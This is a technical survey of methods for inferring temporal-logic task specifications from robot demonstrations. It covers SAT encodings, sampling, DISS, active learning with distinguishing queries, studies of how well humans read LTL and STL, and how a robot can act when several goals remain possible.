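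*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) extends the results to every combination of F, G, X, "and" and "or". With a fixed set of propositions, the problem is NP-complete if the grammar has X with either "and" or "or", F with "and", or G with "or". For every other combination, the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The errand robot's small grammar is one of the hard cases, because F and "and" are enough to make the problem NP-complete, even with only three propositions and exactly one true at each step. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves that the problem is also NP-hard for full LTL.

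Accepting a formula longer than the smallest one helps only in some cases. For X with "and", Mascle and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm whose answer is at most three times the smallest possible size. This corrected the 2021 paper, which had claimed that the factor must grow with the number of traces for any polynomial-time algorithm. But under a prior of 0.2 per node, tripling a formula from eight nodes to 24 makes it about 150 billion times less probable. For DFAs, Mascle and colleagues cite a 1993 proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a polynomial factor unless P = NP.

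These results describe the worst case, and they assume labelled successes and failures. An observer who has only successful demonstrations can easily find a short formula that fits them, such as G true, but finding one that also has a high likelihood is difficult. Some of the methods below do this by inventing failed traces, which brings back the problem of fitting labelled traces.

### Enumeration by size

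The simplest search tries every formula in order of increasing size, so the first one that fits all the examples is as small as possible.

A Bayesian observer can get a similar guarantee by scoring each formula as its prior times its likelihood. Since a likelihood can't exceed 1, a formula with n nodes scores at most 0.2ⁿ in the small grammar. After one morning of a, b, c, the formula a ("start in the mail room") scores 0.2/9 ≈ 0.022. Formulas with three or more nodes score at most 0.008, so the observer can stop after checking the six formulas with one or two nodes.

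After five such mornings, the score of the formula a has fallen to about 0.0000034, and the observer has to check all 1,875 formulas of up to seven nodes. The formula a ∧ F(b ∧ F c) and its other spellings have the highest score, 0.0000128. This search is guaranteed to find the most probable formula, but the observer would have to search further to report how probable it is, because formulas with more than seven nodes still have 6% of the prior.

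Most of the work in enumeration is redundant, because the 6,792 formulas of up to eight nodes have only 59 different meanings. Enumerators therefore discard formulas that have a smaller equivalent. For example, *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) skips forms such as F F φ and G φ ∧ G ψ, as well as any "and" or "or" with two identical sides. These rules remove c ∧ c but not c ∧ F c, which also means c.

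A more thorough method compares formulas on examples, as Barke and colleagues do with programs. Mascle and colleagues describe a basic algorithm that records whether each formula is true at every step of every example, then calculates the values of larger formulas from those of their parts. If two formulas have identical records, swapping one for the other inside any larger formula doesn't change the result on those examples, so an enumerator needs to keep only the smaller one.

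Doubling the number of traces only doubles the work. But with three propositions and all five operators, each extra node eventually multiplies the number of formulas by about 7.9, so enumeration suits short formulas.

### Encoding the search as a satisfiability problem

A satisfiability solver looks for values of true-or-false variables that meet a list of constraints. Neider and Gavran (2018) used one in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* to search for a formula of a given size without listing the candidates. As Fahim and colleagues describe the method, one group of variables records the symbol at each node of the formula, a second records each node's children, and a third records whether the subformula at each node is true at each step of each trace.

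For the formula F c and the trace a, b, c, the node for c is true only at the third step, and the node for F is true at all three. A constraint makes F true at a step exactly when its child is true at that step or later. Other constraints make the top node true at the start of every positive trace and false at the start of every negative one. If the solver proves that no values satisfy the constraints, the observer adds a node and tries again.

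This also guarantees a smallest formula, but size may be counted differently because the encoding can use one node for a subformula that appears twice. For example, F c ∧ X F c has six nodes as a syntax tree but only four distinct subformulas, so the solver may return a formula that a prior based on tree size would not favor.

The solver can take exponential time, and in its basic form it needs a formula that fits every example. A later version allows some labels to be wrong. To handle errors inside the traces, Fahim and colleagues give each altered version of a trace a variable that records whether the solver has selected it. A selected version must agree with the formula, and the solver tries to select at least one version of each trace. With two propositions, ten steps and up to four changes, each trace has 6,196 versions, counting the original.

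The researchers tested the method on traces generated from known formulas. One was a rule for air conditioning, G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), which requires the air conditioning to be on one step after a room is both hot and occupied. They altered the traces in four ways, and for three of these alterations the method returned G(AC → occupied) in 6.5 to 27 seconds. This formula allows the air conditioning to stay off in a hot, occupied room, which the original rule forbids.

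The method also did not exactly recover any of six other formulas. For example, it returned ¬x₀ ("not now") instead of G ¬x₀ ("never"). The researchers judged that it recovered part of the temporal structure in five of the six cases, and its results were generally closer to the correct formulas than those of two versions of an earlier solver-based method.

### Regrowing part of a formula

Markov chain Monte Carlo isn't guaranteed to find the best formula, but it can explore a larger space. One common step deletes part of the syntax tree and regrows it from the grammar. Suppose that the observer has seen a, b, c on four mornings, that the demonstrator chooses uniformly among successful traces, and that the current formula is F c.

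1. The sampler picks one of the two nodes at random, say c.
2. It deletes that node and draws a replacement from the grammar, say a ∧ F c. The proposed formula is F(a ∧ F c), "visit the mail room, then the office".
3. It divides the new likelihood by the old one. Seven traces satisfy the new formula and 19 satisfy the old one, so the ratio is (19/7)⁴ ≈ 54.
4. It multiplies this by the old number of nodes divided by the new number, 2/5, and gets about 22. Because this is more than 1, the sampler moves to the new formula.

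As before, the prior cancels because the replacement was drawn from it. The factor of 2/5 arises because a step back would have to pick the same place out of five nodes instead of two. The sampler would accept that step back, if proposed, only about 5% of the time.

Intermediate formulas greatly shorten the search. To get from F c to g4 in one step, the sampler has to pick c and then grow seven particular nodes, which takes 156,250 proposals on average. Going through F(a ∧ F c) takes about 1,250 proposals for the first change and 3,125 for the second, if the sampler doesn't move to a different formula in between. If no reasonably probable formulas lead to a goal, the sampler may take a very long time to find it.

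As long as the sampler can reach every formula from every other, the share of time it spends on each formula approaches that formula's posterior probability as the number of steps grows. This guarantee holds only in the long run, so the observer still does not know how many steps are enough.

### Sampling differences between two sets of plans

*Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) uses sampling to find formulas that one set of plans satisfies and another does not. Each formula uses one of seven templates, such as "p eventually happens" or "p holds until q", and joins one or more copies of it with "and". Even with this restriction, the "until" template alone gives 2²⁵⁶ formulas when there are 16 propositions. Most steps of the sampler add or remove one copy, rather than regrowing a subtree. A fifth of the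 steps draw a new formula from the prior, which is the only way to change template.

The researchers tested the sampler on known formulas in six planning domains. For each of 18 problems, they drew 20 formulas at random from the templates, then generated 20 plans that satisfied each formula and 20 that violated it. With 2,000 samples, the sampler took less than five seconds. The formulas it returned almost always included the one used to generate the plans, and on average they classified between 94% and 100% of the plans correctly for each problem. Neider and Gavran's solver ran out of time after five minutes in 202 of the 360 cases.

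The comparison favours the sampler, because it searched only the templates used to generate the answers, while the solver considered LTL formulas of any form. The other baseline scored 2,000 formulas chosen at random, so it did not test systematic enumeration. The sampler did have a clear advantage on noisy data. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the plans between the two sets, its formulas still classified over 90% of the original plans correctly. The solver found no formula once they had swapped 10%.

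The templates mattered more in a test on 24 simulated air-combat exercises. The sampler found ten formulas with an accuracy of 96%, but it could not have found the expert's rule because that rule combined different templates.

### Looking for a cheaper way to succeed

If a demonstrator is trying to save effort, each detour is evidence about the goal. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses this evidence to infer formulas from successful demonstrations alone. Suppose the printer is out of the way and the errand robot visits it before going to the office. If the goal were F c, the robot could have saved time by going straight to the office. The observer therefore rejects F c and adds the direct route as a negative example.

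The method starts with formulas of one node and repeats two steps. First, a solver looks for a formula that accepts the demonstrations and rejects the negative examples so far. Then a planner looks for a lower-cost trajectory that satisfies the formula. If the cost is lower by a set margin, which allows for imperfect demonstrators, the trajectory becomes another negative example. If the solver finds no formula, the method allows one more node.

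The method can also learn where each proposition holds, for example the boundaries of the region that counts as "at the printer". It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, equations and inequalities that a locally optimal trajectory must satisfy. If a robot's path bends to touch the corner of a region, the conditions can imply that the region's boundary is there.

Chou and colleagues prove that the method returns a shortest formula under which the demonstrations are optimal, to within the margin, if such a formula exists. The proof assumes that the planner always finds a better trajectory if there is one, which the planner they use for complex robots does not guarantee. The preference for short formulas is also essential, because finding a better trajectory can rule out a formula that is too loose but not one that is too strict. A trajectory that is optimal for one formula is also optimal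 for any stricter formula that accepts it.

In one simulation, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding obstacles. After one demonstration, the method missed the rule that the coffee machine came before the goal, because the most efficient route on that map went in that order anyway. The method found the rule after a demonstration on a second map, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine.

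The researchers also used two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, to teach a simulated robot arm to press a tap's button, pick up a cup and take it to a customer without spilling. The method's first formula let the arm press the button and pick up the cup in either order, and restricted the cup's tilt only once it reached the customer. The second restricted the tilt from the moment the arm picked up the cup, and the third was correct. Each attempt took 30 minutes. The researchers had added operators for "before" and "from then on" to the grammar, which made the correct formula short enough to find with 11 nodes.

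### Searching from the most surprising step

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, also invents labelled examples, but it uses a probabilistic model of the demonstrator to choose which ones to add. In their main example, the coloured-tile grid, an agent slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for a charger. The detour would be surprising if the goal were only to recharge and avoid lava, because a direct route to the charger was available. It makes sense if the direct route would have counted as a failure.

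DISS turns this reasoning into a loop:

1. Choose a small DFA that agrees with the labels so far. At the start there are no labels.
2. Use the causal-entropy planner to calculate how an agent with that goal would behave.
3. Find a point where the demonstration is surprising, and sample a path that leaves the demonstration there.
4. Give that path the opposite label to the one the DFA gives it, add it to the examples and repeat.

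The third step uses a gradient, although the DFA has none. The surprise of a demonstration is −ln P, where P is its probability under the candidate goal. For each point on the demonstration, the planner computes the value of leaving the demonstrated path there. These values are real numbers, so the observer can calculate how a small change in each would affect the surprise.

Suppose the agent has two choices in the water. The detour has a value of 1 and the direct route has a value of 3. The planner predicts that the agent will take the detour with probability e¹/(e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.12, so the surprise is 2.1. The gradient for the direct route is 0.88, the probability of taking it. It is positive, so lowering the route's value would reduce the surprise. DISS therefore samples a direct route that the DFA accepts and labels it a failure. If the next DFA reduces the direct route's value to 0, the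 probability of the detour rises to 0.73 and the surprise falls to 0.3.

When the gradient is negative, DISS selects a path that the DFA rejects and labels it a success. This can happen where chance might have taken the agent somewhere else. If those other outcomes also count as successes, the agent's action looks less risky and so less surprising.

DISS chooses the point at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of the gradient. The paper's formula for these probabilities gives the highest probability to points with the smallest gradients. This is probably a misprint, since the worked example uses the point with the largest gradient.

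A guessed label may be wrong, so DISS searches using simulated annealing. It gives each DFA an energy equal to the length of its description plus the surprise of the demonstrations, so lower energy means a higher posterior. DISS always accepts a DFA with lower energy than the current one. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts one with higher energy, though less often as the search goes on. Every ten rounds, it returns to an earlier set of labels, favouring sets that produced low energies.

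### Two tests against enumeration and random choice

Both experiments used an 8 × 8 grid, where wind pushed the agent down with probability 1/32 at each step. In the incremental experiment, the observer knew that the agent had to recharge and avoid lava, and saw one unfinished demonstration. In the monolithic experiment, the observer saw two complete demonstrations and had to infer the whole task.

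The researchers compared DISS with two other searches. One enumerated the DFAs that accepted the demonstrations, from smallest to largest. The other was DISS with the departure point chosen uniformly at random. This version still used the gradient to decide whether to add a success or a failure, so comparing it with DISS tested only the choice of point.

In both experiments, DISS found more probable DFAs in fewer rounds than either alternative. In the incremental experiment, it needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable one. In the monolithic experiment, its results improved greatly after 15 rounds, when it found that touching lava meant permanent failure. The best DFAs in both experiments included the drying rule. They differed from the intended task on some sequences of tiles, but mostly in ways that made little or no difference to behaviour on this map within 15 steps.

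The advantage in running time was smaller in the monolithic experiment.

| Experiment | DISS | Random departure point | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |
| Monolithic | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |

All three methods spent most of this time building planners. Enumeration tried more distinct DFAs, while DISS often returned to ones it had already scored. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore prefer to count rounds, but an observer with a slow planner may care more about the number of distinct candidates. The evidence is also limited to one map, one task and at most two demonstrations.

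DISS is not guaranteed to find the most probable DFA. It also needs special care when two actions have the same effect. If a demonstration's last action is interchangeable with another, DISS may treat the other action as a different path and label it a failure, which amounts to labelling the demonstration itself a failure. The researchers propose treating actions as identical until some candidate goal gives them different values, but they do not test this.

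Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid searching the whole space by proposing goals from the subgoals an agent has already achieved. In Block Words, if someone has stacked the letters "ower", the observer can compare only words such as "power" and "tower". The method works less well early on, when few subgoals are complete.

### When the search acts as a prior

If a search stops early, any formula it has not tried gets a probability of zero. An observer who enumerates formulas of up to seven nodes can never infer g3 or g4, which have eight. This is true however many mornings the robot repeats its route, and even though the stated prior gives both goals some probability.

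The limit is less obvious when the search is random. A sampler that draws 10,000 formulas independently from the small grammar's prior has only about a 10% chance of trying at least one of the four eight-node spellings of g4. Shah and colleagues' sampler probably had the same problem when it failed to find the right order under one of their priors. Kim and colleagues list their sampler's tendency to favour formulas similar to the current one among the model's biases, alongside its preference for simple formulas.

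DISS also has hidden biases. In each round, it considers only the 20 smallest DFAs that agree with the labels. The researchers also removed white tiles from the labelled paths and replaced runs of one colour with a single tile. This makes the search easier, but it leaves no examples to support a DFA that counts consecutive steps on a tile.

Running the search several times from different starting points can reveal such effects. For the errand robot, one run could start from F c and another from g4. If they give different posteriors, at least one has not run for long enough. Agreement is less conclusive, because runs that all start from short formulas may all miss the same long one. Some runs should therefore start from long or strict formulas.

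The observer can also test the search on a known goal by choosing a formula, generating demonstrations from it and running the search on them. If the search returns a different formula, the observer compares the two formulas' scores on whatever the search was meant to maximise, such as the prior times the likelihood. If the chosen formula scores higher, the search failed to find it. If the returned formula scores higher, a longer search will not help, and the observer needs more informative demonstrations or a different prior or likelihood.

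The results of Fahim and colleagues illustrate the second case. Their method finds the smallest formula that misclassifies no more than a set share of the traces, between 14% and 25% in these tests. If ¬x₀ meets that limit, the method returns it instead of the planted G ¬x₀ because it is shorter, so a faster solver would return the same answer sooner.

The planted goals should include some that the prior makes improbable, because a search that finds only short goals would pass a test made up of short goals. They should also include pairs of formulas that are far apart in the grammar but behave similarly, such as a ∧ X(b ∧ X c) and F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)), because a sampler that finds one may not easily reach the other.

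## Checking an inferred goal and acting on it

Researchers who choose a goal and test whether a method can recover it need a way to score answers that are nearly right. On a real task, nobody knows the true formula, so people have to check the inferred goal another way. A robot may also have to act while several goals are still possible.

### What counts as success

The similarity score from the dinner-table tests, which measures how much the clauses of two formulas overlap, depends on how a formula is written. The template's version of "all three places, in that order" has six clauses, one of them redundant. Leaving out the redundant clause doesn't change the meaning but lowers the score to 5/6, or 83%.

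When the observer has a posterior over formulas, researchers average this score across them, which can hide an error in the most probable formula. In their work on planning with uncertain specifications, Shah and colleagues used a posterior over 25 formulas for setting a dinner table. Its average similarity to the true formula was 85%, but its most probable formula left out a required ordering. A robot that followed that formula violated the ordering in about half of its simulated runs.

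Agreement on new traces depends heavily on which traces the researchers choose, but not on how a formula is written. Suppose the errand robot's true goal is g4, "visit all three places, in that order". On all 27 traces, g3 ("visit all three") agrees with g4 on 22, or 81%. G false, which no trace can satisfy, agrees on 26, or 96%, because nearly every trace violates g4. Averaging the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures corrects for this imbalance, and gives 90% for g3 and 50% for G false. But if the test traces are all successful mornings, g1 to g4 all score 100%.

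A more practical test is to give the inferred formula to a planner in a changed environment and check the robot's behaviour against the true goal. This test exposes a formula that is too loose only if the new map has a shortcut that the true goal forbids, and one that is too strict only if the map makes the extra requirement hard or impossible to meet.

### When more data cannot help

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that if a task includes avoiding lava but the workspace has no lava, nobody can learn that part of the task from demonstrations there. "Recharge" and "recharge and avoid lava" allow exactly the same behaviour there, so every demonstration is equally likely under both and their relative odds stay at the prior. The first task is written F yellow, which has two nodes, and the second is written F yellow ∧ G ¬red, which has six. If the prior shrinks by a factor of 0.2 for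 each node, the second formula starts out 625 times less probable than the first and remains so after a thousand demonstrations.

The likelihood based on counting clauses gives the opposite answer, because each demonstration in a room without lava doubles the odds of "never touch lava". Neither result is evidence about whether the goal includes avoiding lava. An observer can spot such cases before collecting any data by checking, for each clause, whether any behaviour possible in the workspace could violate it.

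Other goals differ on behaviour that the demonstrator could show but never does. An errand robot that always achieves g4 never produces b, b, c, although that sequence would satisfy g1 ("visit the office"). Someone who knows the goal can distinguish g1 from g4 by saying whether b, b, c would have been acceptable.

### Finding a trace on which two formulas disagree

The right trace to ask about is not always obvious. For example, the formula a ∧ F(b ∧ F c) differs from g4, which is F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)), by also requiring the robot to start in the mail room, but no three-step morning satisfies one formula but not the other. A search can find the shortest trace that does. It goes through possible traces one step at a time and replaces each formula with what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, which is called formula progression.

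- If the robot starts in the mail room, both formulas become F(b ∧ F c). They will agree from then on, so the search drops this branch.
- If the robot starts at the printer, g4 stays as it was, but its rival becomes false because the robot has already violated it. Starting in the office has the same effect.

When a trace starts at the printer, the formulas disagree on any continuation that satisfies g4. The shortest such continuation is a, b, c, so the search returns the trace b, a, b, c. Whether the teacher accepts or rejects this trace, the answer rules out one of the two formulas. If the search runs out of branches without finding a disagreement, the formulas have the same meaning, so no question could distinguish them.

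### Labelling traces for a learner

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, by Roy and Huang, turns this search into a complete method for LTLf. The teacher never has to read a formula:

1. The teacher labels ten random traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The learner enumerates the formulas up to a size limit and keeps those that agree with every label. The smallest becomes its hypothesis.
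3. The learner compares the hypothesis with a surviving rival. If no trace separates them, it discards the rival without asking anything. Otherwise the teacher labels a trace on which they disagree.
4. The learner removes every formula that conflicts with the new label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
5. The learner repeats the last two steps until it can't separate the hypothesis from any remaining formula.

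In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a later delivery and make no other pickup in between. At one point the learner's hypothesis allowed two pickups before a delivery. The learner queried the teacher about that sequence, and the teacher rejected it, which ruled out the hypothesis. The teacher had also hinted that a delivery should follow each pickup. The learner reached the right formula after 16 labels with this hint and 20 without it.

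Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, five times each. Twenty targets had two to seven nodes and used three propositions, and the learner could ask about any sequence of them. The other 16 came from four simulated environments (an office, a taxi and two grid worlds with a locked door), where the learner could ask only about possible behaviour. The table compares the full method with a shortcut that stops when the three highest-ranked rivals yield no question.

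| | Any sequence | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 80 |
| Goals found, checking every rival | 100 | 80 |
| Average traces labelled | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Goals found, checking three rivals | 92 | 40 |
| Average traces labelled | 15.5 | 8.7 |

The averages include the initial traces, so the full method needed only 6.2 and 2.5 more labels on average, although it sometimes had to consider 5.1 million formulas. Targets with seven nodes took about 21 labels on average and 32 at most.

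Finding the goal in a given environment means finding a formula that agrees with it on every behaviour possible there. For example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger before it can deliver one, so "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" count as the same goal. Either formula works in that environment, but the choice between them could matter if someone used the formula elsewhere.

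The shortcut's mistakes let us test how well random traces expose wrong formulas. If a formula passes 60 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 5% of traces from the same source. Across four ways of ranking rivals, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas in the runs without an environment, but only 3 of 135 in the environments. Even 300 tests exposed only 21. The formulas they missed were wrong on at most 0.2% of random behaviour, because a robot acting at random rarely gets far enough into a task for the difference to show. Searching for a trace on which formulas disagree is much more effective than testing them on random traces.

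The learner can also request hints, such as whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order. When it used correct hints to restrict the search, it needed up to 16% fewer labels. When it restricted the search with incorrect hints, it found the goal in only 54% to 74% of runs, even when it checked every rival. Using hints only to decide which rivals to compare first was safer, because a wrong hint then excluded nothing.

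The teacher in all these experiments was a program that had the target formula and never made a mistake. A person may mislabel a trace or not have decided what they want, and one wrong label permanently removes the true goal from the candidates. If a person labels 95% of traces correctly and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 16 right in a row is only 44%. A Bayesian learner could lower a formula's probability after a conflicting label instead of deleting it, but would then need more labels. The experiments also set the size limit one node above the target's size, but nobody would know the target's size in practice. Roy and Huang leave human teachers, noisy labels and unknown sizes to future work.

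### Can people check a formula by reading it?

Many of these questions would be unnecessary if people could read an inferred formula and see whether it was right. Researchers often give readability as a reason for using temporal logic. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim by asking people other than its own authors to interpret its specifications.

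In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. They began the work after attending a talk in which the speaker explained the logic incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. The study had four rounds over two years, three with students on a logic course and one with 29 researchers who had used LTL. The first round, with 90 students, produced questions that revealed disagreements, and later rounds reused the most productive ones.

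| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which helps anyone checking an inferred formula. But the researchers still got about one in seven readings wrong, even though the formulas were short. The questions were chosen partly because people had gotten them wrong, so error rates may be lower for ordinary formulas.

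Several of the mistakes would matter to someone checking a goal. About half of the 57 students thought that "p until q" could be true even if q never happened. Others thought that p had to stop once q began. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses this second misreading to introduce more recent work on misconceptions. People also tended to read an "always" into formulas that lacked one. The formula a → F c applies only to the first step, so it means "if the robot starts in the mail room, it visits the office". A reader may take it to mean "whenever the robot is in the mail room, it later visits the office", which is G(a → F c). *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) presents newer test questions that cover both finite and infinite traces.

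The reader of a formula has to understand it and also work out what behaviour it allows. Siu and colleagues asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, to do this for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, then decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

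On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Translating the symbols into English or arranging them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

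Most worryingly, people usually approved specifications that allowed a loss. They may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Successful demonstrations don't rule out goals that are too loose either, so a person reading the formula is likely to miss the same errors.

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people did better when they worked actively through the material, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is higher than the earlier 45%, but the teaching method doesn't explain the improvement, because participants who used it, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who did not.

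These experiments are a reason to show people examples of behaviour alongside a formula, as Siu and colleagues recommend. The results may also be a reason to have people choose between several specifications instead of approving one, since they would then be less able to say yes by default. Traces that satisfy some of the surviving formulas and violate others are obvious examples to show.

### Goals met by doing nothing

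A reader can also approve a formula without noticing that a robot could satisfy it vacuously. For example, G(request → F delivery) means "every request is eventually followed by a delivery." This formula is true of any trace with no requests, so a robot can satisfy it by disabling the request button.

A planner might even prefer to prevent requests. Suppose several requests arrive each day, and the robot attempts each delivery once, before the next request arrives. Each attempt succeeds 90% of the time. A delivery satisfies the formula for every earlier request, so the robot violates the formula only on days when the last attempt fails. It therefore satisfies the formula on 90% of days, while a robot that prevents all requests satisfies it every day.

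To check for empty satisfaction, replace the part after the arrow with "false". The formula becomes G(request → false), which is the same as G ¬request, "there are never any requests". Any trace that satisfies this stricter formula satisfies the original emptily. The check is useful in three places:

- **Demonstrations.** If all of them pass the stricter formula, they contain no requests and so no examples of the robot responding to one.
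- **The robot's plan.** If the plan is certain to satisfy the stricter formula, the robot may be preventing requests, or there may simply be none that day.
- **The environment.** The search for separating traces can compare the two formulas. Any trace it finds contains at least one request and a delivery after every request. If it finds none, the robot can satisfy the original only emptily.

For the errand robot, 14 three-step traces satisfy G(a → F c), but 8 of them do so trivially because the robot never visits the mail room.

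Adding F request to the goal would be a poor remedy, because the robot would fail on any day when nobody made a request. Forbidding the robot from interfering with requests is better, and requires a proposition such as "the robot is blocking requests".

### Acting on several possible goals

When several goals survive, the robot needs a rule for acting on the whole posterior. Shah and colleagues propose four criteria. Each gives a behaviour +1 for a formula it satisfies and −1 for a formula it violates, but they count the formulas differently:

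- **Most likely** counts only the most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage** counts every formula equally.
- **Minimum regret** weights each formula by its probability, so it picks the behaviour most likely to be acceptable.
- **Chance constrained** keeps the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, drops the others, and weights the rest by probability.

Suppose the errand robot is in the mail room with two steps left, and five goals are possible. The table shows which of these goals each of three routes would satisfy.

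| Possible goal | Probability | a, a, c | a, b, c | a, c, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the office, never the printer | 40% | yes | no | no |
| Visit the printer, then the office | 33% | no | yes | no |
| Visit the printer | 12% | no | yes | yes |
| Visit the office, then the printer | 8% | no | no | yes |
| Finish at the printer | 7% | no | no | yes |
| **Chance of being acceptable** | | 40% | 45% | 27% |

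The route a, a, c, which skips the printer, is acceptable under the most likely criterion. Under maximum coverage, the robot chooses a, c, b because that route satisfies three goals, although it is the least likely of these routes to be acceptable. Under minimum regret, the robot chooses a, b, c. None of the robot's other routes scores higher on any of these criteria.

The chance-constrained choice depends on δ. With δ = 0.2, the robot keeps the first three goals and chooses a, b, c. With δ = 0.3, it keeps only the first two and skips the printer. That route has a 60% chance of being wrong despite the 30% limit, because δ limits the probability of the goals the robot ignores, not its chance of failing. δ limits the chance of failure only if one behaviour satisfies every goal the robot keeps.

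Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, and minimum regret when the formulas come from demonstrations. Maximum coverage is a poor fit for an inferred posterior because it would count the same goal twice if two formulas expressed it. The other two criteria save computation when a few formulas have most of the probability.

None of the four accounts for how bad each mistake would be. If visiting a forbidden printer were twice as bad as any other failure, the expected loss from a, b, c would be 2 × 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.95. Skipping the printer would be better, with an expected loss of 0.60.

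Minimizing regret makes a robot cautious when the goals are compatible. Even if it considers "recharge" 625 times as probable as "recharge and avoid lava", it will avoid lava if it can reach a charger safely, because a safe route satisfies both goals.

The dinner-table posterior shows the drawback of this caution. The robot had to place eight objects, three of them in a fixed order, which left 6,720 acceptable orders. Shah and colleagues trained a robot under each criterion except maximum coverage and simulated 20,000 runs of each robot.

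| Criterion | Formulas used | Runs that broke a rule | Different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

On a physical robot, the most likely criterion led to mistakes in 8 of 20 runs, and the other criteria led to none. The true formula was only the fourth most probable, so the robot with δ = 0.3 had dropped it. That robot still rarely broke a rule, presumably because each required ordering appeared in at least one of the three formulas it kept. The minimum-regret robot made the fewest mistakes but used less than a third of the acceptable orders, so it was following restrictions that were not part of the task.

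### Asking by performing the task

A robot can test whether a restriction is real by breaking it and letting a person judge the result. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot performs the behaviour whose chance of being acceptable is closest to 50%. In the errand example, that behaviour is a, b, c. If a reliable teacher accepts it, only "printer, then office" (73%) and "visit the printer" (27%) remain possible. If the teacher rejects it, the probability that the printer is forbidden rises from 40% to 73%.

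Such a test is designed to have a good chance of being a mistake. A mistake is acceptable when the robot is placing plates, but a robot that is unsure whether to avoid lava should run the test in simulation.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated navigation tasks with up to five places to visit and five threats. The learner saw two demonstrations, then performed one to six behaviours for a simulated teacher to judge. For each number of behaviours, they ran 200 trials with different true formulas. They compared the method with learning from the same total number of demonstrations and with asking the teacher about random behaviours.

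Asking about uncertain behaviour gave the posteriors most similar to the true formula, and its advantage grew with the number of questions. Learning from demonstrations alone produced posteriors that were about as confident but less accurate. The researchers suggest that repeated identical demonstrations raised the probability of formulas that were too strict.

They then asked 27 people to teach a robot to set a table with five objects, 15 in person and 12 by remote control. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three of the robot's attempts. Most taught a task that required every object, with the two plates and the bowl placed in a fixed order. Six of the remote participants taught a task that required the dinner plate and then the bowl, allowed but did not require the cutlery, and forbade the small plate.

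The robot then set the table three times for each participant and never made a mistake. Its most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task, but for only 2 of the 6 who taught the second. Because the robot used minimum regret, it could set the table correctly even if its inferred goal still included unnecessary restrictions. The study had no group that taught by demonstration alone, so it doesn't show how much the three questions helped. The participants also taught tasks the researchers had specified, so it is unclear how well the method works when people are less sure of what they want.
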